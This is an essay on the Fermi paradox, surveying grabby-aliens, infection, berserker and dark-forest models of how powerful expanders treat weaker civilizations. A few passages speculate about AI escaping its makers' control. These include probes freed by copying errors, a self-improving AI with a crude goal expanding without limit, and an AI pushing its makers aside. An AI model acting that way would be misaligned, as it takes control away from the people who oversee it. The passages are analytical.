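# What the Fermi paradox implies about how expansionist optimizers treat weaker agents

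## The silent sky and the question of how the strong treat the weak

The Fermi paradox is that civilizations seem to have had ample opportunity to arise and spread through space, yet we see no sign of them. The Milky Way has roughly 100 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old, more than twice the age of Earth, so a civilization elsewhere could easily have had a head start of hundreds of millions of years. But astronomers can explain what they see of nearby stars and distant galaxies with ordinary physics, and nobody has found a visitor in the Solar System.

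Most proposed explanations of the Fermi paradox depend on an assumption about how powerful agents treat weak ones. Old civilizations may wipe out young ones, leave them alone in a kind of nature reserve, or use up the materials from which they would have grown. They may also stay at home and never meet young ones.

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. The name is a little unfair to Fermi. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) draws on letters from three people who were at the table. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might not last long enough to manage it. None of the three remembered Fermi doubting that extraterrestrials exist. The earliest printed use of "Fermi's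 paradox" that Gray could find dates from 1977, two years after another author published the argument the term now usually refers to.

### Hart, Tipler and the empty Solar System

That author was Michael Hart, whose paper *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975) began from the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. Scientists tended to overlook this observation, which Hart called Fact A, because nobody had measured it. Hart argued that if the Galaxy had other civilizations, they would eventually have learned to travel between the stars and would have settled the Galaxy as people settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. This conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations of Fact A, which most of the paper tries to do.

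Hart first considered the physical obstacles. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc². Fusing hydrogen releases about 0.7% of the fuel's mass as energy. If a third of that energy becomes kinetic energy, the ship needs a little over twice its own mass in fuel to reach that speed. It also has to carry fuel for braking, which brings the total to about nine times the ship's own mass. Hart thought this modest.

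A frontier that starts at one edge of a galactic disk 100,000 light-years across would reach the far edge in 1 million years at 0.1c, or 10 million years at 0.01c. Those times are 0.01 percent and 0.1 percent of the Galaxy's age of 10 billion years. If settlers pause at each star for as long as the last trip took, the times double. If they pause ten times as long, the slower crossing takes 110 million years, still only about 1 percent of the Galaxy's age. Hart's figure was 650,000 years at 0.1c without pauses, for a frontier that starts at the Sun and covers most of the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that even probes traveling from star to star at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft would reach every star in the Galaxy within 2 billion years.

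Other spacefaring species may have arisen too recently to have reached us. Hart considered 2 million years ample time for the trip, and the Galaxy is about 5,000 times older than that. If this explanation were right, the first spacefaring species would have taken some 10 billion years to appear, and humanity, the second, would have followed less than 2 million years later. Hart found that coincidence too remarkable to believe.

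Hart's reply to explanations from motive matters most for the question of conduct. Such an explanation has to hold for every civilization, at every stage of its history. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega preferred spiritual contemplation to travel, that might explain why they stayed away in 600,000 BC, but not why they still stayed away a thousand years later, when tastes may have changed, or why nobody came from Sirius or Altair. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in the first part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, call the failure to see this requirement the "monocultural fallacy".

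Hart mostly pictured ships full of settlers. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980), the physicist Frank Tipler considered self-replicating probes instead. These are also called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine can in principle build a copy of itself. When a probe reaches a star, it mines asteroids or comets, makes several copies of itself and its rocket, and sends them to the nearest stars to do the same. Tipler estimated that probes using chemical rockets and a boost from Jupiter and the Sun would travel at about 0.0003c and fill the Galaxy in 300 million years. With better rockets, a probe moving at 0.05c would cross 5 light-years in 100 years. If building the copies took another 100 years, the frontier would advance 5 light-years every 200 years, and the probes would fill the Galaxy in 4 million years.

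The low cost was part of Tipler's argument. He thought three slow probes would make failure very unlikely, at a total cost of about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of what the Apollo programme cost. The makers would pay only for the first few probes, because the rest would be built from local material. The probes would carry on even if their makers died out.

So perhaps nobody ever sent any. Gray is right, though, that the Fermi paradox is not strictly a paradox. It is an argument from a false consequence to a false premise, and it depends on several premises: that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy would fill quickly, that Earth would be among the occupied worlds, and that the occupation would last for millions or billions of years. Gray remarks that two hundred years ago people could have said "they are not here" about dinosaurs. Tipler also conceded that beings with very advanced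 technology could stay in the Solar System undetected if they wished. Fact A is thus strong evidence that nobody has openly settled the Earth, but much weaker evidence that no small machine has ever parked in the asteroid belt.

Carl Sagan and William Newman raised a different objection: advanced civilizations may refuse to build unconstrained replicators because these could become a dangerous infection of the Galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) restates this objection somewhat favorably. The argument is better than the contemplation story because the danger faces every builder, whatever its tastes. But it still relies on motive, so one reckless builder would defeat it. Faulty copies would not necessarily stop the spread either. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that expansion continues as long as probes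 replicate faster than they fail. The puzzle would remain even if such machines were impossible. Ćirković (2009) points out in *Fermi's Paradox* that they sharpen the problem by shortening the timescale, but that slower kinds of settlement also pose it.

### Filters, waste heat and the appetite for resources

The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter ends up as a lasting, expanding civilization the "Great Filter". *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine stages, from a suitable star system through self-reproducing molecules, simple and complex cells, sex, many-celled life and tool-using animals to humanity's present position and then an "explosion" of colonization. Since no such explosion is visible, at least one of the steps must be far harder than it looks. Humanity has already been lucky if the hard step is in the past, but its prospects are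 bleak if that step lies ahead, which is why Hanson would regard the discovery of life elsewhere as bad news. The filter need not be a catastrophe, since a civilization that survives indefinitely but never chooses to spread has also failed to get through it.

Hart relied on the fact that nobody is here, and Hanson also relied on nothing looking altered anywhere else. Using Hanson's evidence requires some idea of what an altered place would look like, and the most general sign is waste heat. Any process that turns energy into useful work gives off some of that energy as heat; an engine with efficiency η that takes in energy E gives off at least (1 − η)E. Better engineering can reduce this heat but never eliminate it, as *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) explains. A civilization that uses a great deal of energy should therefore glow in the infrared.

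A star like the Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Wright and colleagues estimate that humanity generates on the order of 10¹³ watts, so a single star offers some 40 trillion times as much. To collect that energy, a civilization could surround its star with a swarm of orbiting solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. The swarm would dim the star's visible light and re-emit nearly all the energy it absorbed as infrared. Astronomers can look for this infrared light from whole galaxies as well as single stars. In the fifth part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the light of 129 nearby galaxies and found none that needed such swarms to explain it.

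The test can detect expansion only if it involves large energy use. An agent with a small outpost at every star in the Galaxy might be nearly invisible, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* depends on roughly that possibility.

An expansionist optimizer should be the easiest kind of agent to see. It is an agent, or a civilization acting as one, that pursues its goals by taking control of ever more matter, energy and space. "Optimizer" here means only that it steers towards the outcomes that rank highest by its own goals, whatever those are. Very different goals could lead to the same expansion. Hanson observed that even virtual reality addicts with no interest in the stars will want mass and energy to run better computers, and will want to spread out in case of a local disaster. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, extrapolated from the need to survive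 and expected intelligent life eventually to resemble "a horde of locusts". Other writers reject this extrapolation.

### How many there are, and what they do

Explanations of the silence usually combine a claim about how many powerful agents exist with a claim about how they behave. The more agents there are, the less likely each must be to expand visibly if silence is to be plausible. Suppose N civilizations reach the point where they could expand visibly, and each has the same small chance q of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that none does is (1 − q)^N. With 10 civilizations and a q of one in a thousand, the chance of silence is 99 percent. With 10,000 civilizations, a number Hart used for illustration, the same q makes it about 1 in 22,000. For silence to have at least a 50 percent chance, q would have to fall below about 1 in 14,000.

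This is Hart's objection about motives in numerical form, and it could fail if the civilizations are not independent. If one early power polices the rest, or if they all face the same physical limit or strategic danger, then a thousand quiet civilizations are no more surprising than one. Much of the dispute over how civilizations behave is about whether such a common cause exists.

Five cases cover most of the ground.

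| Case | What it assumes about weaker agents | What observers on Earth should see |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | They lose their place, or never arise, because a stronger agent uses the resources. No hostility is needed. | Large altered regions in the distance, unless the expansion moves almost as fast as its own light. Inside such a region there would be no one like us to look. |
| Elimination | A stronger agent destroys them on purpose, usually to prevent future rivals. | Few or no signals, perhaps ruins or hidden weapons. Survivors keep quiet. |
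| Restraint | A stronger agent could take what they have and chooses not to. | An untouched Solar System, possibly with concealed observers. Large works elsewhere, unless the restraint extends to those places or the agent hides them. |
| Non-expansion | Nothing in particular. Strong agents use few resources or stay within a small region, so they seldom meet weaker ones. | No probes here. At most some faint or compact traces around scattered stars. |
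| Nobody there | Nothing. There is no strong party whose conduct could matter. | Natural processes everywhere, however good the instruments become. |

The cases can overlap. An agent might protect inhabited planets and strip the empty ones, showing restraint towards living beings but displacing any that would have evolved later. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) ends with a different set of possibilities: others do not exist, their probes are watching us, or all civilizations are too short-lived to visit. Here the short-lived civilizations count under "nobody there", because a civilization that dies before it can reach other stars never becomes the strong party.

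Displacement is the case people most easily mistake for malice. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) compares it to developers who build apartment houses without a thought for the small creatures on the site. The essay describes Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), which extends the argument to other galaxies and assumes only that a transformed region stops producing observers. Displacement also complicates the evidence, because the displaced are not around to report it, and what survivors may conclude from their own survival depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's place among observers.

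Hanson noticed early that elimination and restraint share a problem. A probe that hunts down other life would do better if it also colonized the systems it visited, since that would give it more probes and deny resources to competitors. A nature reserve needs guards against poachers, and those who use their resources should outgrow those who leave them unused. In both cases the agent has a reason to build things, and large enough works would be visible. Defenders of either explanation therefore need to explain why we don't see these agents.

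A "weaker agent" may be a stranger that a civilization meets in space, or it may be the makers of an AI that has grown more powerful than they are. Tipler discussed both cases. A species could colonize without taking strangers' territory by agreeing to build only around stars without inhabited planets. If it believed that two intelligent species cannot share a niche, its best strategy might be to colonize first or to destroy the others. The makers of self-copying probes might worry that a copying error would free a probe from their control. Tipler suggested three responses: building the controlling program so deeply into the machine that a copy without it could not work, planting colonies able to destroy runaways, or accepting the machines as intelligent beings and heirs with a right to their freedom.

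An agent may treat its makers differently from strangers around other stars. Its makers live beside it, may have shaped its goals, and may be the only ones able to switch it off, while strangers are remote and may pose no threat for thousands of years. An AI might look after its makers but send out probes that dismantle every other planetary system they reach, or it might push its makers aside in its first year and never trouble anyone around another star.

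## Expansion that leaves no room for others

Probes that dismantle every planetary system they reach would displace whoever lived there, and whoever might have evolved there later, even if the probes' makers were not hostile. Berezin (2018) gives a simple version of this argument in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*. If the first life to reach the stars uses whatever it finds to fuel its own growth, it would eradicate all competitors, most likely without noticing them, much as a construction crew destroys an anthill.

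Berezin's argument depends very little on psychology. It defines life by its growth and use of energy, not its intelligence, so it covers biological species, machines and anything else that spreads. Life that stops growing may still deserve moral concern, but it has no bearing on the Fermi paradox. Life that keeps growing has an incentive to take whatever is free, and over interstellar distances nobody can prevent a single bad actor from emerging. Careful makers don't help much, since their self-replicating probes would probably be less careful. One rogue AI could fill a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself, and Berezin sees no use in asking why it would.

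Berezin explains why nobody has erased humanity by a selection effect, since only civilizations that have survived can ask the question. In Berezin's view, it follows that humanity must be the first to arrive and will probably be the last to leave, after destroying everyone else as the construction crew destroys the ants. Berezin considers this future worse than extinction.

That conclusion goes further than the premises allow. An untouched Earth shows that no expander has reached us, but one may well have set out. An expander that started five billion light-years away a billion years ago could not have affected Earth yet. Whether any are on their way depends on how often expanders arise and how fast they travel, and Berezin doesn't estimate either. He also asserts, with little argument, that the first expander erases everyone it meets.

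### Growing bubbles

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, had already modeled expanding civilizations as spheres that start at random places and grow until they run into others. Physicists use the same mathematics for bubbles of a new phase of matter spreading through an old one, such as steam in boiling water. In both cases, the essential quantities are how often the spheres appear and how fast they grow.

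Olson assumes that these civilizations spread in all directions unless others block them, and that they try to control as much matter as they can use. Most advanced civilizations may instead turn inward, but they would occupy an insignificant share of the universe and would not hold back the few that expand. Olson notes the irony that the model works better when more civilizations stay at home, because it treats the universe as smooth, which holds only for bubbles of expansion larger than about 250 million light-years.

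The motives Olson considers have nothing to do with weaker agents. Once a civilization has reached the limits of technology, it can become more capable only by using more resources. It might want to build a brain a billion light-years across. It would also have reason to hurry, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries matter out of reach. Its makers would need only one probe with good enough instructions to start the whole process. Expansion might also start by accident, if someone switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and the AI has no reason to stop at the edge of its home world or galaxy. Olson's later paper *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) defines an expanding civilization as one that seeks control of as many resources as possible as a means to its other goals.

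Such an expansion can be hard to see coming. If it began a billion light-years away and its frontier moved at 90% of the speed of light (0.9c), then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, the first light from the altered region would reach us after 1 billion years and the frontier after 1.11 billion. We would have about 110 million years of warning. At 0.1c, the frontier would take 10 billion years to arrive, giving us 9 billion years of warning. Olson adds a delay between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change, which shortens the warning further. For this reason, Olson could conclude in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) that the modeling is equally consistent with expanders that exist but are out of sight and with there being none.

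### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, think there is a reason to believe that the expanders exist. They build on Olson's approach but use a simpler rule for when expanders arise. Their "grabby" civilizations have four defining properties:

- They all expand at the same speed.
- They clearly change the look of the space they hold.
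- They arise at a rate that grows as a power of time, except that none arises in space that another one already holds.
- They last until another grabby civilization displaces them.

What happens when two of them meet is left open. They might fight, or they might keep a peaceful border.

The model assumes that no newcomers arise inside held space, so its results are not evidence that strong agents displace weak ones. Hanson and colleagues write that their assumptions reject the zoo hypothesis, the idea that advanced civilizations know about us and deliberately leave us alone. They allow that a grabby civilization might let others arise in its territory, but those others should be able to see whose territory they were in, so the model doesn't count them. Strictly speaking, the model excludes only civilizations inside held space that, like ours, see nothing unusual when they look out. A grabby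 civilization could therefore tolerate others openly under the model, but not while hiding from them.

### Hard steps and the deadline

The rule for when grabby civilizations arise is based on a 1983 model by the physicist Brandon Carter, in which intelligent observers evolve through a chain of steps. An easy step takes much less time than the planet stays habitable. A hard step is expected to take much longer than that, so most planets never complete it.

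Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time T and has to pass n hard steps in a fixed order, with average waiting times a₁, a₂ and so on, all much longer than T. The chance of passing one step with average waiting time a before T runs out is about T/a. The chance of passing all of them in the right order is about Tⁿ/(n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ). Nobody knows the waiting times, but they don't depend on T, so the chance of success is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance, and one that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance.

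Medical researchers use the same model for cancer. A single cell has to accumulate several mutations, typically six or seven, and each would normally take much longer than a lifetime. But a person has some 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer.

The model lets us estimate n from Earth's history. On the few planets where all the hard steps happen in time, they are scattered randomly over the habitable period, even if some are much harder than others. The n steps divide the period into n + 1 gaps, including the one after the last step, and each gap has an average length of T/(n + 1). Hanson and colleagues put Earth's habitable period at about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives n = 3.9. Life took perhaps 0.4 billion years to appear once Earth was habitable, and that gap gives n = 12.5. They adopt 6 as a conservative middle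 estimate and regard 3 to 12 as the plausible range, though two gaps are weak evidence for such an important number.

If the law holds, humanity looks early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times longer. With n = 6, a planet that stayed habitable 2,000 times as long as one orbiting the Sun could would be 2,000⁶, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, times as likely to produce advanced life. Almost all civilizations should then arise in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculated that if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, falls within the first 1% of expected arrival dates for advanced life under nearly all the assumptions they tried. Even if no planet stays habitable beyond 10 billion years, n = 6 puts us in roughly the first 11%.

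They explain this with a deadline. The calculation assumes that one civilization's arrival has no effect on whether others arise later. That assumption is false if grabby civilizations will soon hold all of space, because they would prevent the civilizations that would otherwise have arisen over the following trillions of years. Any civilization that sees an empty sky must have arisen before the deadline, and our date is unremarkable among those. On their website, Grabby Aliens, the team call this the most robust explanation of why humans appeared so early, and therefore a reason to believe that loud civilizations exist. This expansion would also displace others by preventing nearly everyone who could have lived from ever existing.

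Inferring from our early date that expanders exist also depends on how one reasons about one's place among observers. Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and reported that he could not reproduce the result that expanders lie in our future. Hanson quotes and answers this criticism in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* on Overcoming Bias.

### Reading speed and timing from an empty sky

Two of the model's three parameters are the power n and a timescale, k. The chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in a given region by time t is proportional to (t/k)ⁿ, as long as no other has got there first. To estimate k, Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations originate. Humanity doesn't have to become grabby for this to work. They need only a non-zero chance that we will within about ten million years, and no reason to think our place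 and time unusual. They compare it to landing on a strange planet and estimating its gravity from how high you feel you could jump, which works just as well if you never jump.

The team infers the remaining parameter, the speed of expansion, from what we don't see. At a typical origin date, grabby civilizations should already hold a third to a half of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we would see many of their territories, most of them looking far larger than the full Moon. Fast expansion would explain why we see none, because the civilizations would already have taken most of the places from which anyone could see them. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit poorly with what we observe, and the team concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

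The astronomer Avi Loeb objected that such speeds would require unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. In Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replied that the high speed is inferred from data, not assumed. That's fair, but the inference assumes that there are many visible expanders. If such speeds turned out to be technically impossible, the empty sky would be evidence against visible expanders being common.

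The inference would also fail if expansion were hard to see, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* objects to the model. Hanson and colleagues similarly allow that the changes may be subtle and that we may not yet have learned to recognize them. In that case, the sky can't be used to estimate the speed of expansion, and astronomers might look for long circular arcs where the territories end.

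Given all three estimates, the model implies that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. It also implies that our descendants will meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years if they expand too, and later if they stay at home. This range reflects both chance and the choice of parameters. The middle half of the simulated waiting times runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years with n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, and from about 0.2 to 0.9 billion years with n = 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light.

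Quiet civilizations could be more common than grabby ones, but they would have to outnumber them by more than 10,000 to 1 for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our Galaxy. For us to expect one that is active there now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million to 1, even if quiet civilizations last a million years each. Loeb took the smaller ratio to mean that humanity's chance of becoming grabby is below 1 in 10,000. Hanson disagreed, arguing that if the Galaxy has had no other civilizations, 10,000 is an upper limit on the ratio, so our chance might be high.

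An expander would therefore rarely find a living civilization in its path unless the ratio is enormous. In this model, expanders displace others almost entirely by preventing civilizations from arising, so the model provides little information about what a powerful agent does when it meets a weak one.

### If none of the steps was hard

The earliness argument depends on there having been hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter had started from the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, although biological evolution and the burning of a star seem unrelated. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger, and Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us. If intelligence usually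 takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, it will tend to appear late on the rare planets where it evolves at all.

Mills and colleagues think humans appeared late in Earth's history because the conditions we needed took so long to develop. Complex cells, animals and humans all need oxygen, and the atmosphere had only traces of it for the first half of Earth's history. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need a little over half of that level to live permanently, and an open fire needs almost 88% of it. Humans could have lived on Earth for only about the last 9% of its history. If they are right, each step toward humans may have been fairly likely once the conditions for it were in place.

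Biologists often assume that an evolutionary step is improbable if it is known to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations, including that the step may also have happened in lineages that died out and left no trace. For example, one group of amoebas acquired photosynthetic structures some 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. Only three species of it are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

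Alternatively, the first success may have prevented later ones. The first microbes to make oxygen by photosynthesis may have outcompeted other lineages before those could evolve the same ability. Their oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, making it hard for life to begin again. In this account, the bacteria are the expanders, and they displace other life through indifference. But organisms that can't use oxygen still live in seafloor mud and other places without it, and Mills and colleagues argue that the range of habitats on Earth has grown over time. An expander with no interest in its neighbors can therefore still leave them somewhere to live.

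They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. The five most popular candidate steps, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps of about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, as the model predicts. Telescopes may eventually help decide the matter by showing how common oxygen-rich atmospheres are on Earth-like planets that are old enough to have them. They should be common if no step was hard, and rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was hard. Biologists have not yet settled the question, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) returns to the genetic code and symbolic language in connection with the Great Filter.

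Without hard steps, there is no basis for the Tⁿ law, the 40–50% figure, the dates for contact, or the strong version of the earliness puzzle. A milder version remains, because most stars outlive the Sun and we might have expected to orbit one of them. The astronomer David Kipping would explain this by supposing that small, long-lived stars don't support creatures like us. Hanson is more optimistic about those stars, partly because ocean-covered planets around them would avoid many of the problems.

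But dropping the hard steps makes it more important to explain how expanders behave. If something like humanity evolves on most planets like Earth, and such planets are not extremely rare, there should be a huge number of civilizations among the 10²⁴ or so stars in the observable universe. Mills and colleagues themselves expect that signs of technology would then be common on old enough planets. Hanson replied to Kipping that almost none of these civilizations can have become visible from a distance, and that this would be very bad news for our own future. Anyone who rejects hard steps needs another reason why so many potential expanders failed to expand, unless the conditions for life are themselves rare.

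### Kipping's infection model

Kipping examined how much of the argument remains without a theory of evolution, partly because hard steps had been criticized. The model's three inputs are a spawn rate, a front speed and a start time. An "infection" is anything that spreads by itself and stops a region from producing observers like us. It need not kill anyone, so probes that turn lifeless planets into computers would count if life could no longer evolve on them.

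The probability that a galaxy has remained untouched until today depends on the spawn rate λ, the average number of infections that start in a galaxy per billion years. Over the T billion years since the start time, the expected number of infections that start in a given galaxy is λT.

Infections can also arrive from elsewhere. In a universe that doesn't expand, a front that set out a time s ago at speed u has reached our galaxy if it began within a distance of u × s. The sphere of that radius has volume (4/3)π(us)³. With G galaxies per unit of volume, fronts start inside it at a rate of Gλ × (4/3)π(us)³. Integrating over starting times from s = 0 to s = T gives the expected number of fronts that have reached our galaxy, (π/3)Gλu³T⁴.

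Let X be the sum of the two expected numbers. If infections start independently of one another, the chance that none has reached the galaxy is exp(−X). The infected fraction of all galaxies is therefore

f = 1 − exp(−X).

Because of the powers in the formula, fronts that move ten times as fast reach 1,000 times as many galaxies, and doubling the time multiplies the number by 16.

Half the galaxies are infected when X = ln 2, or about 0.69. Kipping assumes one galaxy per 100 cubic megaparsecs (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). With fronts moving at 0.1c for the past 9.3 billion years, the simple formula gives λ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ per galaxy per billion years, or one origin per 350,000 galaxies over the whole period. Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of the universe. Galaxies used to be closer together, so early fronts could reach more of them, and the required rate falls to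 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about one origin per million galaxies over the same period.

| Front speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Origins needed to fill half the universe by today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies, or per 24 quadrillion stars |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies, or per 100 quadrillion stars |
| Close to c | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies, or per 100 quintillion stars |

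The later start is deliberately cautious. The rocky planets around the star Kepler-444 formed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old, and Kipping adds the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce a technological species. The earlier start allows for rocky planets forming almost from the beginning of the universe, since astronomers have found no obvious barrier to this.

Only a narrow range of spawn rates produces the half-full state. Ten times as many origins would raise X to 6.9 and the infected fraction to 99.9%, while a tenth as many would lower the fraction to about 7%. Nobody knows the spawn rate to within many factors of ten, so it would be something of a coincidence if it fell in the narrow range where we could simply be living in the empty half.

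The model shows that if infections start more often than the rates in the table, spread at the stated speeds and never stop, most galaxies can no longer produce anyone like us. It doesn't show that the universe is nearly full. We could exist in a universe where infections almost never start, or in the remaining gaps of one that is 99.9% infected. Kipping weighs these possibilities, but the result depends on disputed rules for reasoning about observers.

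That conditional doesn't need hard steps. Olson's bubble geometry doesn't need them either, and Kipping describes the new model as a minimal version of Olson's. The link between fast frontiers and short warnings is also unaffected, as is Berezin's point that a single expander can be enough. But without hard steps, our early date is no longer evidence that such expanders exist.

Kipping had earlier complained that no experiment could falsify the claim that grabby civilizations expand at nearly the speed of light. Hanson replied that we can't directly test any claim about alien speeds until we see aliens, and that we will learn much sooner how fast we can travel. The infection model is also hard to test. It doesn't specify what an infected region looks like, so a natural-looking galaxy could be infected.

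The most doubtful premise in all these models is that expanders stop observers from arising in the regions they occupy. To do that, an expander has to use the planets or starlight on which observers depend for billions of years. Yet stars make up less than a tenth of the ordinary matter in the universe, as Olson notes, and most of the rest is thin gas, so an expander could leave every inhabited system alone and give up very little. The argument works only if expanders attach no value at all to the life in their path, because even a faint preference for sparing it would be easy to satisfy.

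A defender can answer that the preference would have to be very widespread. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 expanders spare living worlds and one is indifferent to them. At 0.1c, with the earlier start, the indifferent ones still spread through half the universe once there has been one expander of any kind for every 1,000 galaxies. This assumes that the others don't get in their way, but an expander that already holds a region may be able to keep later arrivals out.

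## Destroying weaker civilizations before they become rivals

A power that wants to keep later arrivals out could find young civilizations while they still live on one planet and destroy them there. This could explain the silence only if some power has both the means to kill across interstellar distances and a reason to do it.

### Machines that hunt for life

The best-known means comes from Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in 1963 and are about self-replicating war machines that roam the Galaxy exterminating life. The astronomer and novelist David Brin brought the idea into the scientific literature in *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), which catalogued the factors that might decide how likely contact is, from the widely accepted to the extreme. According to a summary on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Brin found the berserker hypothesis compatible with all the known facts.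 In his essay *Xenology*, Brin imagines a civilization that releases the machines by accident.

The berserker hypothesis, in which machines destroy other civilizations, avoids Hart's objection that an explanation based on motive must hold for every civilization. Only one civilization has to be malicious or careless enough to release the machines, which would kill the others even if they wanted to communicate and explore.

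To keep the Galaxy silent, the probes have to stay and watch every star where life might develop. In the Lifeboat summary, they destroy their victims and then themselves, which would explain why we don't see any. But a probe that no longer exists can't stop a civilization that appears ten million years later, and the Galaxy is old enough for a thousand such intervals. If the probes stay, Hanson's point that hunters would do better to colonize as well applies to them. The explanation still works if their makers designed them to stay few, since one dormant probe per planetary system would be very hard to find.

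Probes might instead reduce their own numbers. In one proposal, copying errors turn some of them into predators that use other probes for parts. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) tested this on a network of 500 stars, using the equations ecologists use for foxes and rabbits. Prey probes multiply on local raw material up to a ceiling. Predators multiply by consuming prey and die off without it, so some prey always survive. In a test with one star and a ceiling of 20,000 prey, the populations settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. That is a large reduction, but it does not leave the star without probes, and Forgan called the proposal "weak at best".

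Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, adds that the mutants start later than the original probes, so they can never overtake the originals in every direction. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think Forgan gave the proposal too much credit. A mutant that consumes other probes can probably still consume asteroids, so it can survive when the prey run out. In their model, the mutants drive the originals extinct and then multiply about as fast as the originals would have, so the total number of probes hardly falls.

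### The dark forest

Berserkers need a malicious or careless builder, but Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) gives a reason why a sane and cautious civilization might also kill. Noahpinion's *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd* describes this as the difference between telling people to fear a "Space Hitler" and telling them it is rational to become one. The essay calls the novel's game theory unsound.

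Liu starts from two axioms: survival is a civilization's first need, and civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays fixed. His argument then depends mainly on two further ideas, the "chain of suspicion" and the "technological explosion." The chain of suspicion begins because no civilization can verify another's intentions, since a hostile one would send the same friendly messages as a peaceful one. Even if both are peaceful, neither knows whether the other trusts it or expects to be trusted. The technological explosion means that a primitive civilization may quickly become dangerous. Humans went from the first efficient steam engines to nuclear weapons in less than 200 years, less time than a message takes to cross 200 light-years.

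Liu imagines every civilization as an armed hunter in a dark forest who hides from others and shoots anyone he finds. In *The Dark Forest Rule*, Yu (2015) compares the forest to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live without a government to protect them from one another, but recommends only hiding. A hunter who fires may attract better-armed hunters, so Yu thinks a civilization that discovers another is safest if it keeps to itself.

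Emerging rivals would seem a more urgent threat to a civilization living on ships that travel close to the speed of light. In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) consider ships so fast that time aboard passes 10,000 times more slowly. A rival that takes 10,000 years to develop would do so in one year of ship time. Such ships are also easy to destroy, and Reiss and Feng think the combination gives their crews a strong motive for dark forest behavior.

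Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that any aliens we meet would probably be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. If AI on Earth eventually learns to improve itself, and if Earth is typical, then civilizations millions of years ahead of us should already have produced AGI and then something much more capable. Naudé expects an alien AGI to be dangerous, partly because of the dark forest argument and partly because civilizations compete to colonize first.

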